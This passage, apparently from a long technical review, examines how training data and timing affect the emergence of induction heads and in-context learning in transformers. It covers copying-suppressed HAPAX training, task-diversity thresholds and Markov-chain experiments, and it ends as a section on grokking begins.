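Influential samples are spread evenly over training, which seems to conflict with the finding that timing matters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from three other periods. All three sets worked, and all did better than random replacements by more than three standard errors. But this experiment varied where the samples came from and kept the training steps fixed, so it didn't test the same thing as the experiment with 500-step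 windows.

| | *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* | *Mechanistic Data Attribution* |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters varied | When repeated pairs got extra weight | Which period the replacement samples came from |
| They kept fixed | The rule for choosing tokens | The steps in which the network saw the replacements |
| Range tested | Steps 0 to 5,500 | Samples from steps 1,000 to 2,000 |
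| Induction heads normally form | Around step 7,000 | Steps 1,200 to 2,000 |
| Result | Early weight hinders, later weight helps | Samples from every period help |

The findings are consistent. Training programs normally shuffle their text, so a sample from step 1,000 is much like one from step 1,900, and it makes sense that either works equally well at step 1,400. Shuffling also explains the even spread. The algorithm scores all samples with one set of network weights, so a score measures how useful a sample is to that network, not to the less developed network that was first trained on it.

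The insertion experiments also came relatively late in training. In the smallest Pythia model, the extra copies arrived at step 900, about three quarters of the way to the steep rise. In the other study, extra weight already helped at step 3,000, less than halfway to the formation of the heads. The networks differ too much for these fractions to match exactly, but they suggest that the Pythia experiments missed the early period when extra training hurts. Testing for that harm in Pythia would require inserting the samples within the first few hundred steps.

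The result with 95 percent of samples masked also needs careful reading, because the team masked samples at random and the remaining 5 percent contained the same mixture of text. About 51 of the 1,024 samples in each step still contributed, which was enough to give a noisier version of the same gradient. Wang and Murfet instead removed the strongest repeated pairs, which changes what the model learns from the gradient.

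Randomly masking 95 percent of the tokens is roughly like cutting the batch size to a twentieth, which under the scaling rule of Aoyama and colleagues multiplies the number of steps before induction heads appear by 20^0.37, or about 3. The figure is approximate because the rule describes whole training runs with other models, but it suggests that progress should continue at a slower pace. This is a problem for the paper's claim that the jump comes once the network has accumulated a critical number of tokens. If every token counted equally towards that number, the masking should have brought progress almost to a halt. The number of updates and what the network has already learned at each update appear to matter too.

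## Training language models with copying suppressed

When extra training on repetitive text makes induction heads form sooner, in-context learning improves sooner too. But researchers usually measure that improvement by the loss, and ordinary text repeats itself so often that copying alone could lower the loss. Abstractive tasks require a model to use its context to produce an answer that doesn't appear there, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested whether models still learn these tasks when training does little to reward copying. They later revised the paper and retitled it *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

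### Which tokens still count

Their training method, HAPAX, takes its name from hapax legomena, words that occur only once in a text. It excludes from the loss every token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. In "the cat sat while the cat slept", the second "cat" is excluded because "the cat" has occurred before, but the second "the" still counts because "while the" has not. The rule excludes 31.7 percent of all tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text, so the model still uses them as context. Wang and Murfet had set the weight of repeated pairs to zero in a 3-million-parameter model, and HAPAX does much the same in far larger ones.

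The team used Pythia's architecture and settings to train models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, along with an ordinary model of each size for comparison. The smaller pair was trained on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps, and the larger pair on 52.4 billion over about 25,000. A stricter variant at the smaller size also treats similar tokens as identical, such as "National" with and without a leading space, and removes 52.5 percent of tokens.

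HAPAX removes practice at copying and also trains the model to avoid it. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley". When "Mrs" occurs again, the next word counts towards the loss only if it is not "Dursley", so the model does best by giving "Dursley" almost no probability. This probably explains why the smaller model's accuracy at completing repeated Wikipedia passages rose at first, as it learned the language, and then fell.

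### Copying falls, abstractive accuracy holds up

To measure literal copying, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and asked for the missing one. Accuracy was 66 percent lower in the smaller HAPAX model than in the ordinary one, and 89 percent lower in the strict variant. The smaller HAPAX model was also significantly worse on 23 of 28 tasks whose answer has to be picked out of the prompt, and better on one. Its accuracy at picking the first of three words was 19 percent, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary model. The larger HAPAX model was worse on all 28 tasks.

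Induction heads became rarer and weaker under HAPAX. In the smaller ordinary model, prefix matching scores rose suddenly, and 12 of the 128 heads passed 0.8 before their scores declined. Under HAPAX, only one head passed 0.8, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. With two further seeds, 8 and 9 heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary models, compared with 1 and 2 under HAPAX. HAPAX therefore makes the induction transition much weaker but does not eliminate it.

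The team then tested 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| All 34, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms | 30.3 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 41.8 |
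| Translating single words | 4.3 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Classifying passages and answering questions | 39.2 | 9.4 | 41.2 | 23.2 |

At 1 billion parameters, HAPAX and the ordinary model have nearly equal averages but differ widely on individual tasks. HAPAX does significantly better on 13 tasks and significantly worse on 9. It falls furthest behind on tasks with few possible answers, where the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score by copying it. The second row of the table gives the results with this shortcut removed. The ordinary model's average falls by 5.5 points, HAPAX's rises, and HAPAX does better in 26 of the 28 significant comparisons. At 2.8 billion parameters, it does better in all 29.

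That second test favors HAPAX, though, because a model trained not to repeat itself has an advantage that has little to do with abstraction. If a task has only two labels, such as positive and negative, excluding the correct one means that all five examples carry the wrong one. On judging sentiment, the smaller ordinary model drops from 64.6 to 2.7 percent, probably because it follows the misleading examples, while HAPAX rises from 17.4 to 36.8 percent.

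The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison, because the right answer is seldom among the examples and excluding it hardly changes the scores. HAPAX still scores higher, but perhaps only because it is less likely to repeat a word from the prompt. These results are therefore stronger evidence that suppressing copying preserves abstractive ability than that it improves it.

### When abstractive ability appears

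The timing is clearest in the two further seeds. In the ordinary models, the in-context learning score peaked at 0.45 nats at about step 1,600. Accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples, stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000, then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together. Abstractive ability thus appears after the usual induction transition, and it appears at about the same time even when that transition is weak. In the main run, the two models' curves also began to rise at similar times.

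*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* placed the first gains in task accuracy earlier, at about the time induction heads form. Its checkpoints were sparse, and some of those early gains may have come from copying answers from the examples.

Accuracy counts only correct answers, so it may not show some of the progress before step 3,000. A bigger problem is that an abstractive task tests two abilities at once. The model can infer from the examples that it should name a capital, but it has to recall the name from its weights. If learning facts and vocabulary is the bottleneck, accuracy will rise at the same time in both models even if induction heads make it easier to learn from examples.

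Every version of the smaller model did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so the examples help. Plotting that gain over training would show when the models begin to use the examples, and would test more directly whether induction matters.

### What the two abilities can still share

HAPAX largely removed the jump in copying, but abstractive ability still developed on schedule. The jump is therefore not necessary for abstractive learning. The two abilities also do not share a single necessary cause that produces the jump, because preventing that cause should have held back both.

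The two abilities may still depend on some of the same parts. Layers may have to learn to build on one another's output before either ability can develop. HAPAX doesn't stop them from learning this, and only changes which uses of it lower the loss.

When the team removed the two strongest previous-token heads from the smaller ordinary model, its accuracy fell almost to zero. The same kind of removal did less harm to the HAPAX model, and less still to the strict variant. The models seem to reach similar accuracy in partly different ways. Parts of the induction circuit could therefore contribute to abstractive learning in ordinary training, even though a model can learn without relying on them as heavily.

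### Partial suppression

The smaller HAPAX model keeps about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at copying random tokens, which may be enough to support abstractive learning. The strict variant tests this possibility, with less reassuring results. It averaged 10.9 percent on the abstractive tasks, about half the ordinary model's score. When the right answer was kept out of the examples, it scored 12.8 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the ordinary model.

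Şahin and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter rule, which also removes tokens that teach useful things other than copying. This is plausible, because the strict variant named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1 percent against 29.6) and translated better (7.9 against 4.3). But removing the last of the copying could also have caused some of the loss. Training a model with 52.5 percent of tokens removed at random would help separate the two causes.

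The weaker heads that remain may also matter. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. These heads still find the right position but discourage copying from it. To avoid repeating a pair, a model must first find its earlier occurrence, so HAPAX training favors keeping the part of the circuit that finds matches, and abstractive learning could still be using that part.

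The team suggests another way the remaining heads could form. Previous-token heads also form for reasons other than copying, and later heads may begin to match on the information they supply. To test this, the team took an early layer's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when previous-token heads had formed, and inserted it into the same model with its random initial weights. The highest prefix matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads whose scores rose were among the strongest at the end of training, so the initial weights influence which heads become induction heads. But an increase of 0.046 is far too small to explain how a head reaches a score of 0.8.

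### Less training, but more of it on the right tokens

With 31.7 percent of tokens removed, the smaller HAPAX model trained on 28.5 billion tokens instead of 41.7 billion. As a control, the team trained a model with the same share of tokens removed at random. At step 5,000, the loss on new text was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the control and 3.76 for HAPAX. Having fewer tokens accounts for only about 3 percent of the gap between HAPAX and the ordinary model, and the rest comes from which tokens HAPAX removes. The control's training stopped at step 5,000, too early to show how random removal would affect final scores on abstractive tasks.

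The change could also have helped abstractive learning. Because HAPAX averages the loss over the remaining tokens, each counts 1.46 times as much as in ordinary training. A model can't predict these tokens by copying, so they are probably the most useful for learning abstractive tasks. If induction heads normally help with such tasks, the extra weight may have made up for losing those heads. Random removal can't test this, because it doesn't change the balance between tokens that can be predicted by copying and tokens that can't. A better control would give the same tokens 1.46 times their usual weight while still training on the repeated pairs.

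### Attempts that models got around

Before settling on HAPAX, the team tried to suppress induction heads directly, but the models compensated each time. One attempt added a penalty on prefix matching, measured on random repeated sequences. The models learned to avoid the penalty on those sequences but kept copying in natural text. Aoyama and Wilcox used a similar penalty in two-layer models and found less in-context learning. Still, the HAPAX team's failed attempt suggests that a low prefix matching score on random tokens is weak evidence that a larger model has stopped copying.

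Applying the penalty to natural text lowered the score on both kinds of sequence. The models could still copy random tokens because their heads read the information from the position next to the penalized one.

The team also re-randomized the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. When the team also reset the optimizer's record of past gradients for those heads, training got stuck, and prefix matching rose in every head. Training seems to find some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss, so HAPAX changes the loss rather than intervening on the heads.

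Compensation is also a reason to be careful with the main result. If a model that loses its copying heads can develop another way to copy, a model that loses one way of learning abstractively may develop another.

### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models, and rated their evidence as medium and correlational. They preferred their loss-based score to accuracy on particular tasks because the score does not depend on the choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours.

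HAPAX supports them on that measure. In the two further seeds, the ordinary models' score settled at about 0.42 nats, while the HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative. In these models, which are much larger than the ones with smeared keys, most of the gain in ordinary training therefore depends on learning from repeated pairs. But HAPAX removes the reward for predicting those pairs, whatever mechanism the model uses, so this does not show that induction heads in particular produce the gain.

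Measured by task accuracy, the HAPAX models kept their abstractive ability despite a negative score, so the score can't stand in for that ability. The ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* support this, since removing function-vector heads, which represent the task, hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Some function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, which raised the possibility that function-vector heads have to develop from induction heads. But function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and abstractive tasks still depended on them, so they probably don't need a strong induction stage first.

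Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the score using only texts in which neither token 50 nor token 500 completes a repeated pair. The ordinary model's score then rose gradually and did not differ significantly from HAPAX's, which suggests that the usual jump in the score reflects a jump in copying. However, this selection puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage, because copying gives the wrong answer at the tokens that remain. There are also more earlier pairs to copy by token 500 than by token 50, so new copying errors could hide a sudden gain in some other use of context.

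The original proposal by Olsson and colleagues also covered related circuits that match similar items as well as identical ones. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head also helped with translation. When a sentence appeared in English and then in French, the head attended to the English word whose translation should come next. HAPAX does not discourage such a head, because a translated word does not complete a repeated pair. Concept heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens, were about as strong under HAPAX as in ordinary training.

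HAPAX is therefore good evidence against the idea that strong literal-copying heads must form before abstractive learning can begin. The broader idea that abstractive learning relies on circuits built in a similar way is still open. Testing it would require also suppressing the concept heads during training, which a rule based on repeated tokens can't do.

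## Changing the number of tasks and the value of simpler solutions

The models in the last section kept learning ways to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. The training data determine which solutions lower the loss, and a network often learns a simple one first. It may memorize its training tasks or rely on a crude statistic of the context before it learns a general rule. Researchers can make these simpler solutions more or less useful by changing the statistics of each sequence or the task diversity, meaning the number or variety of distinct tasks in the training data.

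Experiments that vary the number of tasks can reveal a threshold or a timing shift, which are easy to confuse. To find a threshold, researchers train many networks on different numbers of tasks and compare them after training. To find a timing shift, they compare when the jump occurs within each run. A threshold across trained networks does not show that any of them improved suddenly during training.

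### A threshold among finished models

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trains transformers on linear regression. Each sequence has up to 16 examples, and each example pairs an input x, a list of eight random numbers, with an output y = w·x plus noise. The task is the list of weights w, which stays the same throughout a sequence and which the network has to infer from the examples. In training, w always comes from a fixed set of M lists.

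A network that has memorized this set should estimate w as

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is an average of the M training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. A network that has learned regression in general should use ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which depends only on the examples in the context (the rows of X and the entries of y).

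Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the training tasks are lines with slopes 1 and 3, and a new line has slope 1.2. After 16 typical examples in which the noise averages out, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 1.18.

Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. Those trained on many behaved like ridge regression, although memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The team located the threshold by training each network on more sequences from the same tasks. It was the number of tasks above which this extra training moved the network's predictions towards ridge regression instead of the memorizing predictor. For an eight-layer model, the threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether the team doubled the batch size or the number of steps.

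For any fixed amount of training, performance on new tasks changes smoothly with M, but further training moves the network in different directions below and above the threshold.

The team also followed smaller models during training, where the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With few tasks, the predictions first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorization. The step at which they turned back was proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed it by 39 percent. Because this is a shift in timing, the threshold might only separate runs that had turned back from runs that had not yet done so. But models trained on more than 1,024 tasks had still not turned back after 2 million steps, although the rule predicts that they would have done so by then. The learning rate was falling towards the end of these runs, which would slow any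 late change, so the evidence for a true threshold is good but not conclusive.

### How the data favour memorizing or reading the context

The idea that the statistics of the training data determine which of the two solutions a model learns goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022). In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, they found that transformers learn in context when the training data include many rare classes and are bursty, meaning that items appear in clusters. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a network small enough to analyse.

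Reddy's network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP classifier. It receives eight items with their labels and then labels a target item. Each item is a noisy version of one of K class vectors, and each class keeps the same label, one of 32, throughout training. If the context contains an item from the target's class, the network can either copy that item's label or use the label it memorized earlier in training. Reddy tested in-context learning on new classes and memorization on contexts that did not contain the target's class.

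| Change to the data | Probable effect on learning speed | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | Slower memorizing | More in-context learning, less memorizing |
| More variation within classes | Slower memorizing | More in-context learning, less memorizing |
| More items of the target's class in the context | Faster in-context learning | More in-context learning, less memorizing |
| Some contexts without the target's class | Reading the context can't bring the loss to zero | Memorizing |
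| A few common classes and many rare ones | Fast memorizing of common classes only | Both |

The middle column gives Reddy's proposed explanation, in which the network learns both solutions independently and the one that removes most of the loss first leaves little gradient for the other. In the last row, the frequency of a class is inversely proportional to its rank. With 1,024 classes, the ten most common make up 39 percent of the items, so the network can memorize them quickly, while the loss on the many rare classes still trains it to read the context. If the frequencies fall more steeply, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss to have this effect.

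### One race, two kinds of result

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested this explanation on a simpler task. They randomly assigned one of two labels to each of K items. Every context had 100 labelled items, including a copy of the target. A one-layer transformer memorized the labels when K was well below about 10,000 and read them from the context when K was well above it.

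The network could have switched because it had no room for more labels, or because memorizing more labels took longer. To separate these explanations, Nguyen and Reddy reduced the network to an MLP that memorizes and an attention head with two adjustable numbers. One, β, controls how strongly the head attends to the copy of the target, and the other, w, controls how much the label it reads affects the answer. With N items in the context, these numbers at first follow

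dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N)w·e^β.

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, and c₂ also depends on what the MLP has memorized. At the start c₁ is about ½, and it falls as the MLP memorizes. Both equations contain c₁, so memorizing slows in-context learning. Until in-context learning has formed, it hardly affects memorizing.

These equations can produce both a threshold and a timing shift. To see how, ignore changes in c₂ and suppose that c₁ decays as ½e^(−t/τ), where more training items make τ longer. Let R be the time in-context learning would take if the MLP memorized nothing. It then takes

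t = −τ ln(1 − R/τ)

if τ is greater than R, and otherwise never happens.

| Memorizing time τ | In-context learning forms at |
|---|---|
| 0.9R | Never |
| 1.1R | 2.6R |
| 2R | 1.4R |
| 10R | 1.05R |

Above a threshold value of τ, trained networks read the context instead of memorizing, and among the networks that make this jump, it comes earlier as τ grows. The network can represent both solutions on either side of the threshold. Slow learning causes both late and missing jumps here, because a network that is too slow loses the gradient it needs to jump.

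The race also explains much of the variation between runs. Nguyen and Reddy derive that the time needed for in-context learning depends exponentially on the initial values of w and β. Near the threshold, a small difference in R determines whether the head forms. Their runs there split into networks that memorized and networks that used the context, with few in between. Zhao and colleagues found two similar clusters of runs.

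Nguyen and Reddy do not claim that speed always sets the threshold. Depending on the architecture, a network may reach the limit of its capacity first.

### When a simpler solution helps the jump

Memorizing can prevent in-context learning from forming, but a different shortcut can help it form. In Reddy's network, accuracy rose slowly before the jump because the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random. This raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 and lowers the loss from 3.47 to 2.08 nats.

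To explain how this leads to a jump, Reddy reduced the network further to three numbers: p, the strength of attention to the previous token in the first layer; m, the strength of matching in the second; and s, how well the classifier turns a label it receives into the right output. With N labels in the context and L in total, the loss is

ln[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)],

where

z = s(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = s·e^y/(e^y + 2N) and y = m·e^p/(e^p + N).

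The first layer's attention is nested inside the second layer's, which is nested inside the classifier's softmax. When all three numbers are zero, only s has a gradient. That gradient has size (L − N)/[L(2N + 1)], or 0.044 for 32 labels and a context of eight. The gradient of m is at first proportional to s, and the gradient of p is proportional to both m and s. The network therefore learns s first, by picking labels from the context. As s grows, m and then p begin to grow, and the exponentials make the loss fall very steeply.

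This resembles the product-of-components model, except that a simpler solution trains one component by itself. If L equals N, the gradient with respect to s is also zero at the start, and all three numbers begin at a saddle point.

Reddy tested this in the two-layer network by using only eight labels and showing each one exactly once in every context, so that the shortcut of picking a label from the context was no better than guessing. The network learned to use the context properly in only two of six seeds. In the other four, it improved slowly and settled on a worse solution. Judging by the clamping experiments, cutting the number of labels from 32 to 8 should also have made copying easier, but this did not make up for losing the shortcut.

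Reddy also built a version of the circuit in which the target could not attend to labels in general more than to items. The induction head still formed abruptly and in the same way. The shortcut therefore probably helped by training the classifier, as the three-number model also implies, rather than through any attention pattern.

Nguyen and Reddy derive a similar effect from a much weaker shortcut. Because the target is a copy of one of the 100 context items, its label is more likely to be whichever label is more common in the context. Always guessing the more common label is right only about 54 percent of the time, but learning to do so pushes w in the direction that leads to in-context learning. If every context has exactly 50 labels of each kind, this push disappears, and the initial weights determine whether the network moves towards in-context learning or a worse solution.

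### When a simpler solution delays it

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports what seems to be the opposite effect with Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. The team trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to predict the next state in a sequence. They generated each training sequence from a new chain with two or three states and random transition probabilities.

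The network can predict from frequencies, by counting how often each state has occurred in the context, or from pairs, by counting what has followed the current state. The second method is best. If state i has occurred with a successor nᵢ times and state j followed it cᵢⱼ times, the best estimate of the probability of j after i, with k possible states, is

(cᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + k).

A version of the induction head can compute this by attending to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current state, instead of only one.

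At first the transformer gave all states equal probability. Its predictions soon came close to those based on frequencies, stayed there for a long time, and then changed rapidly to those based on pairs. After this jump, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to the tokens that had followed the current state. A one-layer transformer did not make the jump. This is good evidence of reorganization, because the team identified a different computation before and after the jump, and the loss has no cut-off that could have hidden the change.

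Edelman and colleagues then changed the training chains to find out whether the frequency solution helped or delayed the jump. Consider two states, A and B, with transition probabilities

| | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| Now A | a | 1 − a |
| Now B | 1 − b | b |

In the long run, A makes up (1 − b)/(2 − a − b) of the sequence. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, this is 80 percent, so always giving A a probability of 0.8 is a decent prediction. If a and b are both 0.9, each state makes up half the sequence, so their frequencies don't help predict the next state, but pairs of consecutive states still predict it with 90 percent accuracy.

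The team trained networks on several mixtures, from chains where frequencies give the best possible predictions to chains where they give almost no information. They tested every network on the original chains. The networks trained on chains where frequencies were uninformative learned much faster and had no long plateau. So the jump came earlier when the simpler solution was unavailable in training, even though the test still contained chains where frequencies help.

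A simplified model suggests a reason. After the first step of training, its first layer favours the current token over the previous one, with a strength proportional to

E[π₁² + π₂²] − ½,

where π₁ and π₂ are the long-run shares of the two states. For random chains this equals 1.5 − ln 4, or 0.11. When a = b, both shares are ½ and it is exactly zero. A first layer that reads the current token, with an untrained second layer, simply counts frequencies, so the shortcut trains the first layer to look in the wrong place.

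This accounts for the apparent conflict with Reddy's experiment. Picking labels from the context trains a classifier that the induction head later uses, whereas counting frequencies trains first-layer attention that the network later has to undo. A simpler solution may therefore make the jump happen earlier or later, depending on which components the two solutions share. However, the simplified Markov model spends little or no time on the frequency solution, so it explains a bias towards that solution better than it explains the length of the plateau in real transformers.

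### A fixed set of chains

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues gave their network unlimited data. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the network could not succeed by memorizing chains. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) made memorization possible again by generating all sequences from a fixed set of K chains with ten states. They compared the predictions of a two-layer transformer with MLP layers to those of four methods. Two of the methods generalize from either the frequencies or the pairs of states in a sequence, and the other two use one of these statistics to recognize which of the K chains produced it.

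Soon after training began, nearly all networks generalized from frequencies. What happened next depended on K:

- **Below a first threshold,** the network memorized the chains. It recognized them by frequencies at first and then gradually came to use pairs.
- **Between the first and second thresholds,** it jumped to generalizing from pairs and later drifted into memorizing.
- **Above the second threshold,** it made the same jump and, the team believes, would never memorize however long it trained.

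Above the first threshold, the time of the jump did not depend on K, so extra chains did not make the pair statistics harder to learn. The simple race above predicts more variation, with a noticeably late jump just past the threshold. Perhaps memorizing chains removes little of the useful gradient until after the jump.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race, as Nguyen and Reddy did, and the second to a limit on how many chains the network can store and recognize. The main evidence for this limit is that the delay between the jump and the later return to memorizing grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold. Raising K from half of K₂ to 90 percent of it would make the delay 25 times as long. Such fast growth near one value of K suggests a real limit, but runs of finite length can't confirm that the delay becomes infinite.

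The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is probably closer to the second one, because their smaller models also moved towards the general solution before moving away from it. A limit on storage only partly explains how the threshold changes with model size. Making their small model deeper or wider raised the threshold, as expected if a bigger network can store more tasks, but making their larger model wider did not.

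The internal measurements also show that these computations differ. In networks that generalized from pairs, the second layer attended to tokens that had followed the current state. In networks that memorized, it attended broadly over the sequence, while the MLPs helped identify the chain and retrieve its probabilities. A network between the two thresholds therefore reorganizes twice, and only the first change is abrupt.

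### Training on several kinds of task

The studies discussed so far all varied the data within one kind of task. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) combined different kinds. Each sequence gives the network up to 120 examples of an unknown function, which it has to infer. One task uses linear functions and another uses quadratic ones. In sparse parity, each input has ten entries of +1 or −1, and the network has to identify which two or three of them are multiplied to give the answer.

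They trained 12-layer transformers on every combination of six such tasks, with three seeds each. The table gives the average number of training steps before the loss left its plateau.

| Tasks trained together | Parity of two inputs | Linear | Quadratic | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 | 9,700 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 2,300 |
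| 6 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,900 |

(Leaky ReLU is a linear function whose negative outputs the task halves.)

More practice on each task can't explain these shifts, because the team kept the batch at 64 sequences and divided it equally between the tasks. The linear task took about 2.3 million sequences to leave the plateau when trained alone, but about 20,000 linear sequences when trained with five other tasks, more than 100 times fewer. The team also normalized each task's loss to give every plateau a height of about 1, so that no task would dominate because of its scale. They also report shorter plateaus when one task supplied half the data and four others supplied an eighth each.

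Combining the tasks must have helped beyond any head start that an easy task gave the rest. With six tasks, every task left its plateau by step 3,200, whereas even the easiest took 9,700 steps when trained alone.

Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share a structure that is hard to learn, and that training on several tasks makes it easier to learn. To test whether the tasks share such a structure, they trained a network on one task until it left the plateau and then switched it to another. The plateau on the new task was usually much shorter than when training started from random weights, so the network had learned something from the first task that helped with the second.

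The structure the tasks share is not just an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of an item and returns the value that followed it. The team trained networks to do this, but starting from those networks did not significantly shorten the plateaus on the other tasks. It is still unknown what the tasks share.

On the plateau, the network had already learned to use the context to recognize which kind of task it faced, but not which particular function. It gave the best answer possible without knowing the function, which on the parity of two inputs means 55 percent accuracy instead of 50. This suggests that the missing step is inferring the function from its examples, which all six tasks require in some form.

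Adding tasks does not shorten every plateau. Combining quadratic functions with Regbench, a task based on artificial languages, shortened the quadratic plateau but not the Regbench one. The benefit did extend to one task with real words, in which the network learns from examples which of four words to pick. This task alone had a plateau of more than 180,000 steps, and adding a version with two words reduced it to 3,200.

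### Why diversity speeds up some jumps and delays others

Singh and colleagues found that more character classes or more labels delayed the jump, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But "more diverse data" means something different in each experiment:

| What increases | Main effect | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Classes or labels that one circuit must tell apart | Matching or copying needs more precision | Later jump |
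| Fixed tasks that the network could memorize | Memorizing takes longer | More networks generalize |
| Kinds of task that share a hard step | The shared step gets useful gradient from several tasks | Earlier jump |

In the clamping experiments, the network could not memorize labels, so adding classes or labels made the circuit's task harder without weakening any competing solution. In Reddy's task, labels were fixed, so adding classes also slowed memorization. Matching may have become harder there too, but that mattered less than the slower memorization.

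Kim and colleagues added new tasks. In the component model, this would be like having several products that each have their own a and b but share a difficult factor c. Each product gives c a gradient when its own a and b are above zero, so learning c no longer depends on one particular pair. Adding more classes of the same kind, by contrast, makes an existing factor harder to learn without adding sources of gradient.

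The team illustrates the benefit with a two-layer network that has to produce 15 outputs from the same hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in different ways than when they combined them in similar ways. A plausible reason is that similar outputs all depend on the same few directions among the features, which leaves the other directions with little gradient. The amount of data and the number of outputs were the same in both cases, so the result supports the idea that variety itself helps. But the experiment is an analogy, because the network does not use context.

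### Difficulty, incentive and achievable loss change together

Every experiment in this section changed more than one property of the training problem. Adding classes makes memorizing harder, but may also make matching harder. Adding a task changes which gradients the network gets and how often it trains on the other tasks. So even when a change clearly moves the jump, it is hard to tell which effect moved it.

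The two-state Markov chain is simple enough to distinguish some of them. The table gives the average loss in nats for each method, assuming the sequences are long enough to estimate the probabilities accurately.

| Training chains | Equal guess | Frequencies | Pairs | Gain from frequencies to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b independent, each from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| a = b, from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
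| a = b, from 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

Going from the first row to the second removes the frequency solution, but it also changes the lowest achievable loss and more than doubles the network's gain from moving on to pairs. If a network learned faster on the second set, the reason could be that no shortcut had misdirected its first layer, or just that the gain was larger. The token-weight experiments showed that a larger gain can by itself make a jump happen earlier.

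Edelman and colleagues dealt with one of these problems by testing all networks on the same chains, so the different achievable losses in training could not distort the comparison. But the gain from using pairs still varied across their mixtures. With the chains in the third row, frequencies are still useless, but the gain from using pairs is the same as for the original chains. If networks trained on these chains also jumped early, a larger gain from pairs could not be the cause, and the case that the frequency solution delays the jump would be much stronger. If they jumped at the usual time, the size of that gain would probably explain the earlier result.

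## Moving the delay in grokking

In the last section, networks either memorized their training tasks or learned a general rule. In grokking, a network does both. It soon gets nearly every training example right, stays close to chance on new examples for a long time, and then quickly learns to answer those too. Researchers have found many ways to shorten this delay, so grokking is a good test of whether moving a jump can identify its cause.

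The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers below 113 and has to give their sum modulo 113. Researchers train it on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and test it on the rest. Each number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 41 comes after 40.

### Less training data, longer delay

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect in small transformers. In its most striking example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. Its training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but its test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so a threshold in the accuracy measure cannot explain the delay.

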